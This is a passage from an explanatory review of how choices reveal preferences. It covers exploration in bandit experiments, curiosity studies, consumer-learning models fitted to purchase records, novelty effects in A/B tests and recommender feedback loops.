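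People pick the lesser-known machine more often when six choices remain than when only one does. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, found this again with 65 participants who played more than 150 games each on average. They call it directed exploration. In games where participants had played each machine twice, so that neither was better known, participants more often picked the machine with the lower average so far when six choices remained than when only one did. Wang and Wilson call this random exploration.

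A preference learner with the settled-chooser model would misread both patterns. From the long games, it would infer that the person places extra value on the less-known machine, but that extra value would mostly disappear in the short games, even though the person wants points in both. It would also estimate a lower $\beta$ from the long games, as if the person had become worse at choosing. The newcomer's first visit to restaurant B misled the learner in the same way.

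Wang and Wilson also tested whether random exploration is really random. They gave participants the same four opening plays twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. If a person picks the machine with the lower average with probability $p$, and the randomness is fresh each time, the two choices should differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

If chance alone determined when people picked the worse-looking machine, somebody who did so 30 percent of the time would choose differently 42 percent of the time after seeing the same payouts twice. If the choice depended only on the payouts seen, the two choices would never differ. Participants fell between these extremes. Using a model of the choices, Wang and Wilson estimated that the particular payouts people had seen drove at least 14 percent of the variability. Up to 86 percent was random or came from causes unrelated to those payouts.

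The 14 percent matters because the settled-chooser model treats every slip as independent. If some apparent slips recur whenever a person faces the same situation, they average out more slowly than independent slips would, and more data will make a preference learner too confident. The effect is modest in this task.

Directed and random exploration also seem to be at least partly separate processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* used magnetic stimulation of that part of the brain and found an effect only on directed exploration. People's attitudes to delayed rewards are also correlated with directed but not random exploration, which fits the economists' results about discounting. A single number for slips, such as $\beta$, can't represent both processes.

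It is less clear how well these findings carry over to matters of taste. Participants in the horizon task know exactly how many choices remain and have practised on many games of both lengths. Participants in the fruit game played only once, at one length, and those with more rounds to come did not explore more at the start. Practice may explain the difference. In another experiment from the music project, according to Research Features, people made 30 choices between chart songs and songs by new artists and favoured the chart songs. They also rated the chart songs more highly, so they may have chosen them because they liked them rather than to avoid the unknown.

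### Choosing to find out something unpleasant

Participants in the horizon task could use what they learned. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan report four experiments on people who had little or no use for the information. The Association for Psychological Science describes the experiments in *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*.

In the first experiment, 54 students were waiting for what they thought was the real study. The researchers showed them some pens, supposedly left over from another experiment, and said they could click them to pass the time. Half the students had five pens with red stickers, which gave electric shocks, and five with green stickers, which didn't. The other half had ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some would shock them. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports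 27 students in each group.

The students with yellow pens clicked about five each. Those who knew what each pen would do clicked about three, one green and two red.

The students in the second group knew which pens would shock them, and they clicked those twice as often as the harmless ones. A preference learner with the settled-chooser model would conclude that they liked electric shocks. More likely, they were curious about what the shock felt like and had nothing to learn from a harmless pen. The groups also differed less in how many shocks they got than in how often they clicked. If half of the yellow pens were live, the other group's five clicks would give an average of 2.5 shocks, against two for the students who knew. The experiment is therefore good evidence that uncertainty makes people click more, but weaker evidence about how much pain they will accept to resolve it.

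The third experiment also recorded how people felt. Participants saw 48 buttons on a screen. Buttons marked "nails" played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, buttons marked "water" played running water, and buttons marked with a question mark were equally likely to play either. People who saw mostly question marks clicked more buttons than people who saw mostly labelled ones (about 39 compared with 28), but reported being less happy afterwards. A system that used clicks to measure enjoyment would have rated the less happy group as enjoying the task more.

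In the fourth experiment, online participants could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant-looking insects. Those who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice clicked on fewer pictures and felt better overall. This suggests that many of the clicks did not express a considered preference. The same person could therefore appear more or less interested in the insects depending on whether they had been asked to make a prediction first.

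Loewenstein's theory of curiosity, which *Choosing the negative* summarises, explains how people could click so many times without any lasting liking for the pens. People feel curious when there is a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Clicking a yellow pen closes one gap, but the next yellow pen opens another. A preference learner would infer a habit from these clicks, although each one answered a separate question.

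Other studies mostly support the idea, but not entirely. Yagi et al. (2023) found that uncertainty draws people towards negative information, and that ageing does not change this. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, participants rated lotteries that could bring gains or losses, and were more curious but less happy when the outcome was more uncertain. This agrees with Hsee and Ruan's finding that curiosity and enjoyment can move in opposite directions. However, the ratings were the same whether or not participants would get to see the outcome, which should have mattered if they were curious because they expected an answer. The researchers suggest participants may have had too much else to keep track of.

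*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* is closer to the pen experiment. Participants spent time alone with their thoughts and a device that could give them shocks of different strengths. They showed no clear preference for the shock of unpredictable strength, which is evidence against uncertainty being especially attractive. But most of them tried all four settings, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. In a second study, participants could sample each setting before the thinking period began, and fewer of them shocked themselves during it, as one would expect if people in the first study were partly trying to find out what the shocks felt like.

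Researchers who ran an earlier experiment of this type suggested that people would rather shock themselves than sit and think. *Is thinking really aversive?* disputes this, pointing out that 57 percent of the participants never pressed the shock button and only 17 percent pressed it more than twice in 15 minutes. Even the presses that did occur don't show a preference for shocks over thinking, since someone can press once to see what happens and then go back to their thoughts.

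### Tastes that people never discover

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed what became known as the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable tastes but have to discover them through experience. Their choices are erratic when a task is new and become consistent with practice, feedback and a reason to choose well.

If Plott is right, people have a true ranking of their options, and their later choices should reveal it better than their early ones. Waiting for those later choices would then solve part of a preference learner's problem. Many psychologists have doubted that such a ranking exists. Delaney and colleagues note that psychological models often have no stable underlying preferences, only preferences that people construct when they have to choose. In that case, a person's choices might become stable even though there was no earlier ranking for a preference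 learner to recover.

Most of the evidence for Plott's hypothesis comes from experiments in which choices improve with repetition. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that violates the standard theory of rational choice. Repeating the choices reduced the pattern only when participants received feedback. In other experiments, practice reduced the gap between what people would pay for an item and what they would accept to give it up.

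Such results may show people learning how a task works rather than learning what they like, a distinction made by Braga and Starmer (2005). For example, Noussair and colleagues (2004) told people what an item was worth to them and found that repeated auctions brought their bids closer to that amount. These people had no taste to discover, so they must have been learning how to bid. The food auctions in *Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions* are one of the few tests designed to separate the two kinds of learning, and their results favoured learning about the food.

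How much people need to discover about their own tastes depends on what they are choosing. Kahneman and Snell found in 1990 that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, but Loewenstein and Adler found in 1995 that people fail to predict how their tastes will change. Assuming that someone's preferences are settled is therefore likely to be safer when they buy their usual sandwich than when they choose their first musical instrument.

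Delaney and colleagues studied which tastes people fail to discover when trying a fruit means giving up a unit of something else. In their game, each of ten fruits appeared in a given round with a probability of either 25 or 50 percent, and participants could buy three or six units a round, depending on their group. Only 16 percent of participants tried all ten fruits within 10 rounds, and 50 percent within 20. The shares who tried every fruit that was better than bread, the option of known value, were 26 and 58 percent.

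Participants were more likely to miss a fruit that rarely appeared, that came with a low initial guess, or that appeared alongside more attractive options. So a person's failure to buy something partly reflects what else was available. When the initial guesses were noisier, participants were less likely to try a valuable fruit, because it was more likely to look bad at the start, and more likely to try one that was not valuable.

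Participants with larger budgets were also more likely to try everything. Of those who could buy six units a round, 36 percent did, compared with 27 percent of those who could buy three. If the same is true outside the laboratory, purchases will reveal less about the tastes of people with less money, and a preference learner will not be able to detect this from the purchases themselves. A person with a small budget who buys the same few things every week may have had fewer chances to find something better.

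In this game, learning also affected the consistency of choices, which revealed preference theory requires. Delaney and colleagues counted a choice reversal whenever a participant bought more of A than of B in one round and more of B than of A in a later one, with both available each time. The fruits' values never changed, so none of these reversals reflected a change of taste. After the first five rounds, reversals became rarer toward the end of the game. According to the fitted trend, participants with the smaller budget and the more accurate guesses still reversed their choices in about 30 percent of rounds at the end of the 10-round version and 21 percent at the end of the 20-round version.

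In this game, one purchase revealed a fruit's exact value. Real tastes were harder to learn in the music experiment. After 50 tracks, people's expectations for pop/rock still differed from their estimated tastes by about half a point, down from 1.9 points when the researchers first estimated the gap from listening habits. Part of that drop is automatic, because they used the same ratings to estimate both the expectations and the tastes. Delaney and colleagues expect people to have even more trouble discovering their tastes in houses, jobs and partners, which they can't sample in small amounts.

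The order of choices contains some information that the totals leave out. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel extend the theory of revealed preference to dated choices, so that an observer can test whether a person's early inconsistencies fit a process of preference discovery. They note that most firms already record when their customers buy.

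## Purchase records and online product tests

Shops, pharmacies and apps record choices that people made with their own money and time. The settled-chooser model would do little harm outside the laboratory if customers had usually finished exploring before those records began. That seems roughly true of detergent, but not of medicines, unfamiliar restaurants or new app features.

### How much customers explore

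Eric Schulz and colleagues (2019) analysed about 1.6 million orders that 195,333 customers placed with an online food-delivery service. Customers seemed drawn to some restaurants partly because they were uncertain about them, much like the people who picked the less-known machine in the horizon task. They also seemed to use what they learned from one restaurant to judge others they hadn't tried.

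In several years of purchase records from more than 280,000 supermarket shoppers, the longer a shopper had been buying the same product, the less likely they were to try another. In a changing market, a sensible learner should become more likely to try another, because what they know about the alternatives goes out of date. One explanation is that people come to like what they choose. A long run of purchases would then be good evidence that the shopper likes the product now, but not that they preferred it at the start or that they couldn't have come to like another as much.

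Patients often have to try a medicine to find out whether it suits them. Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, followed 34,972 patients in the Rome area who took drugs for ulcers and similar conditions between 1990 and 1992. Among patients whose treatment lasted eight prescriptions, 10.0 percent switched drugs at the second prescription, 8.8 percent at the third, 3.1 percent at the fourth and 8.8 percent at the fifth. Crawford and Shum suggest that the early switches were experiments and that the later ones came from patients who had learned that a drug wasn't working, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

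These figures may understate switching. The records gave only the month of each prescription, so Crawford and Shum left out anyone who received two different drugs in the same month, which probably removed some of the fastest switchers.

### Fitting tastes to a shopping record

Economists who estimate demand have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Their usual data come from shop scanners and show what each household bought, when, and at what price. In the simplest model, each brand has a fixed value to the household, and the household picks brand $j$ with probability

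$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\alpha_j-wp_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_k-wp_k}}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the household's taste for the brand, $p_j$ is the price and $w$ is how much the household minds paying. This is the Boltzmann formula with the price taken into account. The analyst looks for the values of $\alpha$ and $w$ that make the recorded purchases most probable.

Suppose a household buys brand A four times as often as brand B when the two cost the same, and equally often when A costs a dollar more. The difference in taste is then $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and an extra dollar on A's price cancels it. The analyst concludes that A is worth a dollar more to this household than B.

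More elaborate versions let tastes differ between households. But Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) point out in *Learning Models* that most work in this tradition, with few exceptions, assumes consumers know exactly what each product is like. If the household has never tried B, the dollar may measure only what it will pay to avoid an unknown detergent.

### Shoppers who learn

Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane dropped that assumption in 1996, in a model that many later economists built on. (They are also two of the three authors of the survey by Ching and colleagues, which describes the model in detail.) In it, shoppers start with a rough idea of each brand's quality. Each use gives them a noisy reading of the true quality, because a detergent may remove one stain and not another. They combine the readings by Bayes' rule. If the variance of their initial uncertainty is $\sigma_0^2$ and the variance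 of the noise in one use is $\sigma_\delta^2$, then after $N$ uses the remaining uncertainty is

$$\sigma_N^2=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2+N/\sigma_\delta^2}$$

Advertisements enter in the same way, as noisier readings.

A shopper who thinks ahead also counts the value of finding out. Take an old brand $o$ of known quality $Q_o$ and a new brand $n$ that the shopper currently expects to have quality $Q_n$. If the shopper doesn't mind risk, they buy the new brand when

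$$w_QQ_n-wp_n+e_n+G>w_QQ_o-wp_o+e_o$$

Here $w_Q$ is how much quality matters, each $e$ is a passing whim, and $G$ is the gain from trial, which is how much better the shopper expects their future choices to be because they tried the new brand. $G$ is positive while the shopper has something to learn and shrinks as they learn. A model with fixed tastes has no $G$, so an analyst who fits one to a trial purchase will count the gain from trial as part of the taste for the new brand.

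Shoppers who dislike risk have a reason to do the opposite and stay with a familiar brand, even if they expect the new one to be better on average. Ching and colleagues note that an analyst can't tell from the raw data how strong each of these motives is. Two households with the same tastes could therefore leave very different records, with one switching brands constantly and the other never.

The analyst sees the purchases but not how well the detergent worked. Erdem and Keane therefore simulated many possible histories of good and bad experiences, calculated how probable the recorded purchases were under each, and averaged those probabilities. This is a larger version of the reasoning in the restaurant example, where the diner's move to A revealed a disappointing meal at B.

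They fitted the model to purchases of liquid detergent by 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, over 51 weeks. For comparison, they fitted a popular model in which a household's "loyalty" to a brand is a weighted average of its past purchases, with recent ones counting more. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the loyalty model scored 7,531, a model of short-sighted learners scored 7,384, and a model of forward-looking learners scored 7,378.

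The large gap between the loyalty model and the other two is evidence that shoppers' accumulated experience affects what they buy. The two learning models differ only slightly, so the records contain little sign that people bought detergent to find out about it. Ching and colleagues think this is unsurprising for such a familiar product, since shoppers had a fairly good idea of a new detergent's quality before trying it.

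The choice of model also changed the conclusion about advertising. In the loyalty model, advertising had no significant effect on which brand people bought. When Erdem and Keane used the learning model to simulate a large, lasting increase in advertising for the brand Surf, simulated sales barely changed for about four months but had risen substantially after seven or eight.

Learning seems to be faster with medicines. In Crawford and Shum's model, drugs differ in how well they suit each patient, and patient and doctor find out by trying them. They estimate that a single prescription removes more than two thirds of a patient's initial uncertainty. If uncertainty means variance, the formula above gives two thirds when the noise in one reading has half the initial variance. A second prescription would remove another 13 percent of the original uncertainty, and a third about 6 percent.

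Patients who took ranitidine, the most popular drug, received it again 94 percent of the time. A preference learner that treated each of ten ranitidine prescriptions as new evidence would be far too confident, since most of what the patient learned came from the first. But it would often be right about the drug. In Crawford and Shum's simulations, patients who experimented and learned ended up nearly as well off as if they had known from the start which drug suited them. The hot stove effect seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because a patient who feels no better has a strong reason to try something else.

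Learning also makes it harder to measure how much people benefit from a product. Economists usually calculate the benefit from the demand curve, which shows how much people buy at each price. Ching and colleagues warn that this method fails when people are still learning, because the curve then depends on what they know as well as what they like. An advertisement can therefore shift the curve without changing their tastes.

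### Taste, habit or learning

A record of someone buying the same detergent twenty times in a row doesn't distinguish between three possible explanations. The buyer may have always liked it best. They may be in a habit, so that each purchase makes the next more likely without teaching them anything. Or they may have tried it once, found it good enough, and never learned what other detergents are like.

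Analysts can easily mistake differences in taste for learning. Suppose half of all households buy brand A 90 percent of the time, the other half buy it 10 percent of the time, and no household's last purchase affects its next. Brand A then makes up half of all purchases, but a household that has just bought A buys it again 82 percent of the time, and one that has just bought it twice in a row does so 89 percent of the time. The rate rises because the longer a household's run of A purchases, the more likely it is to be one that buys A 90 percent of the time. An analyst who assumed that all households had the same tastes would wrongly conclude that people were growing surer of A with each purchase.

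An analyst who allows for differences in taste but not for learning can just as easily make the opposite mistake. In the restaurant example, B pleases each diner 80 percent of the time, yet a quarter of diners settle permanently on A. The analyst would conclude that this quarter prefers A.

More data of the same kind won't settle the matter. Ching and colleagues cite a 1984 result by the economist Gary Chamberlain showing that, in models of choice like these, a sufficiently complicated pattern of differences between people can always account for the data without any effect of past purchases on later ones. To find such an effect, an analyst has to assume something about how tastes vary, and to attribute it to learning, they also have to assume something about how habit and learning each affect purchases.

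Even stockpiling can look like learning. Different teams of economists fitted a learning model and a model of shoppers who stockpile during sales to essentially the same data. Ching and colleagues report that the two models fit about equally well. Both predicted, for example, that frequent discounts would make people less willing to pay full price, in the learning model because shoppers take a low price as a sign of low quality, and in the stockpiling model because they wait for the next sale.

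Researchers can get more information by asking people what they like. *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* (Shin, Misra and Horsky, 2012) used survey answers and purchase records from the same consumers. The brand beliefs people reported predicted their purchases well. The model "vastly overstated" how much people were learning about packaged goods when it left out the survey answers. Including them considerably reduced the evidence for learning across the whole group and substantially changed the estimates of how individuals learned.

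The distortion arises partly because households were already buying products before the purchase records began. A household that likes A has probably been buying it for years. If the analyst assumes that all households start the record with the same beliefs, this household's steady purchases of A look like the result of good experiences during the study. Shin and colleagues argue that ignoring differences in taste can bias the estimate of learning in either direction, though in their data it made learning look much more important than it was.

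However, the survey can't show where people's beliefs came from. Someone who says they like A may have learned that by trying several brands ten years ago. The result is good evidence that most people had little left to learn about these products during the study, but weaker evidence that they never needed to learn. The survey also can't rule out that some people settled on the wrong brand early on, since they would report the same mistaken beliefs when asked.

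An earlier study with the same kind of data, *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models*, found that the standard model without survey answers overestimated both brand loyalty and price sensitivity. Models that leave out the effect of past choices can instead underestimate price sensitivity, and *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) warns that they tend to treat habit as indifference to price. A shopper who buys the usual brand after its price goes up may care about the money but not have looked at the alternatives.

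Such errors could be expensive with generic medicines, which are chemically equivalent to branded drugs but cost less. In *Consumer Learning and the Entry of Generic Pharmaceuticals*, Bairoliya, Karaca Mandic and colleagues found that people's bias against generics depends heavily on their experience. Models that left out both learning and differences between consumers grossly underestimated how strongly demand responds to price. A seller relying on such a model would think patients were attached to the brand when many hadn't tried the alternative.

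Several economists have tried to separate habit from learning. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that shoppers tended to repeat their last choice even after flexibly adjusting for differences in taste. They reasoned that if learning caused the repetition, the last purchase should matter less to experienced shoppers, who have little left to learn. In their data on margarine and frozen orange juice, it did not matter less, so they attributed the repetition to loyalty created by past purchases.

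Ching and colleagues dispute the test because a disappointing purchase makes a learner less likely to buy the product again, while a good one makes them more likely to. The average effect of the last purchase on an inexperienced shopper could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, and experience might appear to make no difference even if people were learning. The objection weakens the test, but the conclusion is still plausible for these products, since most adults already know whether they like orange juice.

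Matthew Osborne's 2011 study of laundry detergent allowed for learning and a cost of switching brands, and found evidence of both. When Osborne left learning out, the model underestimated by up to 45 percent how much a change in one brand's price would shift sales of another. Ching and colleagues caution that what Osborne called a switching cost might be part of the learning process, for example if people give extra weight to their most recent experience.

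All of these estimates depend on what the analyst assumes about purchases made before the record began. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) found that common shortcuts can distort the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the record is relatively long.

Purchase records are more useful when they begin as a person enters the market. Hardly anyone buys nappies before having a child, so the birth of a first child marks that point clearly. Ching, Erdem and Keane used this in a separate study, and their results suggested that learning and deliberate trial purchases were quite important, and stockpiling much less so. Trying products makes most sense when buyers have a lot to learn and will keep buying for a long time, as new parents do with nappies. A preference learner could use similar events,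 such as a customer's first order in a category, to judge when a purchase is likely to be a trial.

### When the novelty wears off

Unlike economists with scanner data, companies that run websites and apps can change what people see and watch the result. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users a new version of the product and compares them with users who keep the old one. If the new version gets more clicks, the company usually takes that as a sign that people like it.

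But people also click on a new feature to find out what it does. The extra clicks may fade as they get used to it, which researchers call a novelty effect. In a primacy effect, the feature's measured benefit grows because it becomes more useful as people learn how to use it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) groups both effects as "user-learning".

The messaging platform WeChat tested a panel of trending topics in its search box on 3.6 million users for 20 weeks. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* reports that the panel increased the number of days a week on which people searched. The gain fluctuated with no clear trend for seven weeks, then fell steadily from about the eighth week. WeChat suspected a novelty effect and didn't launch the panel.

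Most companies would have stopped measuring long before then. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and cites a survey of 13 organisations which found that most tests last two weeks or less. After two weeks, or even six, the trending-topics panel would have looked like a lasting success.

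It is less clear how often a fading effect leads to a wrong decision. The experts agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how much they matter. When Pinterest tested badges, the markers that signal something new in an app, the number of people using Pinterest each day rose by 7 percent. The gain later shrank to 2.5 percent, but the badges still increased use. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

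This fits the theoretical results for learners, in which finding the best option is much easier than estimating how much better it is. The Netflix figure measures only whether the company would have made the same choice. A preference learner that used Pinterest's early figures to estimate how much people valued the badges would have overestimated the lasting effect almost threefold.

In some tests the direction of the effect changes too, and Sigerson and colleagues say this is more common when a company changes the quality of what people see. Bing deliberately gave some users less relevant results. They worked harder at refining their searches to get the same task done, which might have looked like greater interest, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Facebook removed some of its filters against low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group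 of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

These reversals look like mistakes that people corrected with experience. People took a while to find out that the search results or posts had become worse, and until they did, their behaviour was a misleading guide to what they wanted. But people may also have enjoyed something at first and then tired of it. A fading effect is consistent with both explanations, and it was similarly hard to separate exploration from boredom in the music experiment.

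### Estimating the lasting effect

The surest method is to run the test for longer, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing fully replaces a well-run long experiment. But companies want answers within weeks, and some have found ways to estimate how much of a gain will last. The simplest is to ignore the first few days of data, as one platform at the workshop does, though this wouldn't have helped WeChat.

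Another method compares people who have had the feature for different lengths of time. Suppose a new button brings 10 extra clicks per 100 users on the day they first see it. Two weeks into the test, the company gives the button to a fresh group and finds that the original users click 7 times fewer per 100 than the newcomers. Both groups have the same button on the same day, so the difference should come from getting used to it. The analyst repeats the comparison at different stages of the test and fits a curve of the form

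$$f(t)=\gamma+\alpha e^{-kt}$$

where $t$ is the time since a user first saw the button. As $t$ grows, the curve levels off at $\gamma$. If that is a loss of 8 clicks, the lasting gain is 2.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, improve on this by using every group that joins during the test and giving more weight to the more precise comparisons. To check their estimates against known answers, they added artificial effects that faded at a known rate to 14 days of real clicks from 41,768 users. Their method's uncertainty ranges were half as wide as the older method's, but the average error in the lasting effect fell only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13.

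They also simulated an advertisement that people click on at first and then ignore, and that drives some users away. The advertisement looked harmless because the average gain in ad clicks, 0.32 in the first week and 0.02 in the long run, covered only the people who stayed. When the clicks lost from departing users were included, the total over users' remaining time on the service fell by 0.70. A preference learner that uses data only from current users has the same problem, because the people who disliked the service most are no longer in the data.

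The forecast depends on the effect fading the way the curve assumes. The gain from WeChat's trending topics showed no clear decline for seven weeks, so a curve fitted to the first two weeks would have given little sign of a later decline.

A third approach, used by many companies, is a surrogate index, which uses past data to predict a long-term outcome from short-term behaviour. For example, an analyst might find that people who click a lot in their first week are usually still active six months later, and then assume that extra clicks caused by a new feature also predict long-term activity. If those clicks come from curiosity about the feature, they probably don't, and the forecast will be too high. This is the settled-chooser mistake again, because the analyst treats every click as evidence of the same thing.

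Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, avoid that assumption by predicting effects from earlier effects. They collected 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. To forecast a new feature's effect on day 55, they look at how its effect changed over the first 20 days, find the past experiments that developed most similarly, and see how those turned out. If the effects in those experiments had faded by day 55, the forecast will be lower. They report that this method predicts more accurately than surrogate methods that use the same daily averages. However, it needs a large collection of long experiments, which few platforms have, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

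The outside researchers who analysed the WeChat test built week-by-week forecasts from several measures of how people used search. Given the first eight weeks of the trending-topics test, their method predicted the later decline, with an average bias of 0.098, against 0.274 for assuming that the early gain would continue. But its individual forecasts varied more, and its mean squared error was about twice as large (0.233 against 0.106). Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that the short-term effect on the measure a company cares about is often as good a guide to the long-term effect as any more elaborate method.

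These methods estimate an average over thousands of users, and most rely on a comparison group that the company chose at random. A preference learner that only has data from one person clicking on a new button has no record of what that person would have done without it. The average doesn't indicate whether this user was curious or had found something they would keep using.

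## Recommender systems and AI assistants

A recommender system usually infers what a person likes from their clicks and those of many other users. It also influences those clicks, because people mostly click on what it shows them. An early mistake can therefore change the clicks that would otherwise have corrected it.

### How one click can shape a feed

A film viewer may watch a musical to find out whether musicals are any good, but the service logs it as something the viewer liked. Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) note in *Familiarizing with Music* that music services often do the same with any play longer than 30 seconds. The film service then shows more musicals, which leaves less room for westerns and thrillers. The viewer chooses from what is shown, so some of the next films they watch are also musicals, and the service counts these as confirmation that the viewer likes musicals.

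Suppose a viewer enjoys musicals and thrillers equally and clicks on half of the films they see, whatever the genre. The service shows one film at a time. It picks the genre at random in proportion to the viewer's past clicks, and it starts as if the viewer had already clicked once on each. If the first real click is on a musical, the count becomes two to one, and from then on musicals make up two thirds of the feed on average. Among viewers whose first click is on a musical, three quarters end up with mostly musicals, and about a fifth end up with more than 90 percent musicals.

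If two thirds of a viewer's clicks were on musicals, the settled-chooser model would infer a preference for musicals of $0.69/\beta$, and its uncertainty would shrink with every click. The true difference is zero, which the service could discover by dividing clicks by showings, since the viewer clicks on half of the films shown in each genre.

If the viewer instead clicks on thrillers twice as readily as on musicals, thrillers eventually fill almost the entire feed, although this viewer would still enjoy some musicals. A service that always shows the leading genre would show only musicals after the first click, and the viewer would be stuck in much the same way as the diner whose robot copies the most frequent request.

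*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this loop with communities of 100 users. Each user multiplies every item's apparent value by a weight that falls with its position in the list, then picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place has to look about six times as good as the one in first place to be chosen over it. When the simulated service learned from its users once and then stopped, similar users' choices became slightly more alike for a while. When it retrained in every round on all the data so far, their choices kept growing more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, and the users got no extra benefit. Users whose choices became most like their nearest neighbour's tended to benefit least.

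These users had fixed tastes and knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's value before choosing it. The simulation shows that the loop can cause harm even when people have almost nothing left to learn, but it doesn't measure how much exploration adds to that harm. *T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating recommender systems, includes a version of the experiment, so researchers could rerun it with users who know much less.

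### Learning from a user who accepts almost anything

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who explores. The system recommends one option at a time, such as a film genre, and the user accepts or rejects it. A user who accepts finds out how good the option was this time, but the system observes only the acceptance.

The user keeps an average for each option and a margin of uncertainty around it. If the user has accepted $n$ recommendations in total and $n_i$ of them were for option $i$, the margin is

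$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\ln(\rho n)}{n_i}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how willing the user is to explore and $\rho$ allows for changes in the user's confidence. The user rejects an option only if some other option is clearly better, meaning that even the low end of the other option's range is at least as high as the top of this one's.

Suppose $\alpha=\rho=1$ and the user has accepted thrillers 75 times and musicals 25 times. The margins are 0.35 for thrillers and 0.61 for musicals, so the user keeps accepting musicals until their average enjoyment falls 0.96 points below that of thrillers. This gap is large, since enjoyment of a single film varies around its genre's average with a standard deviation of 1 in this model. The system can therefore infer from an acceptance only that musicals are not yet clearly worse, whereas it can infer from a rejection that the user has found something clearly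 better. Most recommenders instead treat the click as the informative event.

Yao and colleagues designed a method that relies on the user's rejections. In the first phase, the system recommends one option until the user rejects it, moves on to the next, and starts again once the user has rejected them all. This gives the user plenty of experience with options they don't mind. In the second phase, the system always recommends the remaining option with the fewest acceptances and drops it for good as soon as the user rejects it. The last option left is the system's answer.

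The first phase has to be long because early rejections are unreliable. After $n$ acceptances, the chance that the user's average for a given option is off by more than the margin is at most about $2/n^\alpha$ (with $\rho=1$). With $K$ options, the chance that at least one is off is at most $2K/n^\alpha$. To keep that below a target error probability $\delta$, the system must wait for

$$n=\left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

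acceptances before it starts to trust rejections. With five options and $\alpha=1$, that means 200 acceptances for an error probability of 5 percent and 10,000 for 0.1 percent.

If a system could see the payoffs, the number of trials it needed would grow only with $\log(1/\delta)$, so the same improvement in reliability would take roughly 2.3 times as many trials instead of 50 times as many. It could also set its own standard of evidence, whereas a system that sees only acceptances and rejections depends on the user's, which rises slowly with experience. Yao and colleagues proved that no method with only this information can do substantially better in the worst case.

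The figure of $1/\delta$ applies when $\alpha=1$. For a user who explores more, with $\alpha=2$, the first phase takes only 100 acceptances to reach an error probability of 0.1 percent, because such a user rejects nothing without strong evidence. The second phase takes longer for the same reason. With $\alpha=0.5$, the first phase would take 100 million acceptances. A user who rejects things quickly is therefore much harder to learn from, although a recommender might treat those early rejections as clear preferences.

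Yao and colleagues compared their method with others on 1,000 simulated users for each number of options. The best option was half a point better than the next, and the target error probability was 1 percent. The standard method in the table is designed for systems that observe independent payoffs, and here it treats acceptances as payoffs. The simplest method recommends every option equally often and picks the one with the most acceptances. It uses as many recommendations as the two-phase method.

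| Options | Recommendations, two-phase method | Correct, two-phase method | Correct, standard method | Correct, most accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 437 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 940 | 100.0% | 95.9% | 70.1% |
| 20 | 4,017 | 100.0% | 94.7% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 20,344 | 100.0% | 93.0% | 13.0% |

Counting acceptances fails because the user keeps accepting several good options, so the totals for those options stay close together. The standard method does much better, but it misses its 99 percent target when there are five or more options. Yao and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on early responses, which the user gives while still inexperienced.

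The two-phase method is slow for real use, since it would take more than a year with 20 genres and ten recommendations a day. It also depends on the user behaving as modeled. However, when a tenth of the responses were random, a version that drops an option only after several rejections still found the best of 100 options 96.5 percent of the time, against a target of 95 percent. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) allows for users who learn less efficiently and who judge an item from their experience with similar ones.

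This user is in one respect easier to help than the diner who gave up on restaurant B. The margin around a neglected option widens as the user gains experience with other options, so a user who has wrongly rejected an option will eventually accept it again if the system offers it.

### Do people's ratings hold still?

Bandit methods for recommendation usually assume that a person's average enjoyment of each option stays the same. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with paid online workers who read 50 comic strips and rated each from 1 to 9. The strips came from five series: a family comic, an office comic, a gag comic, and two political comics, one conservative and one liberal. Comics suited the test because most people don't have strong opinions about them beforehand.

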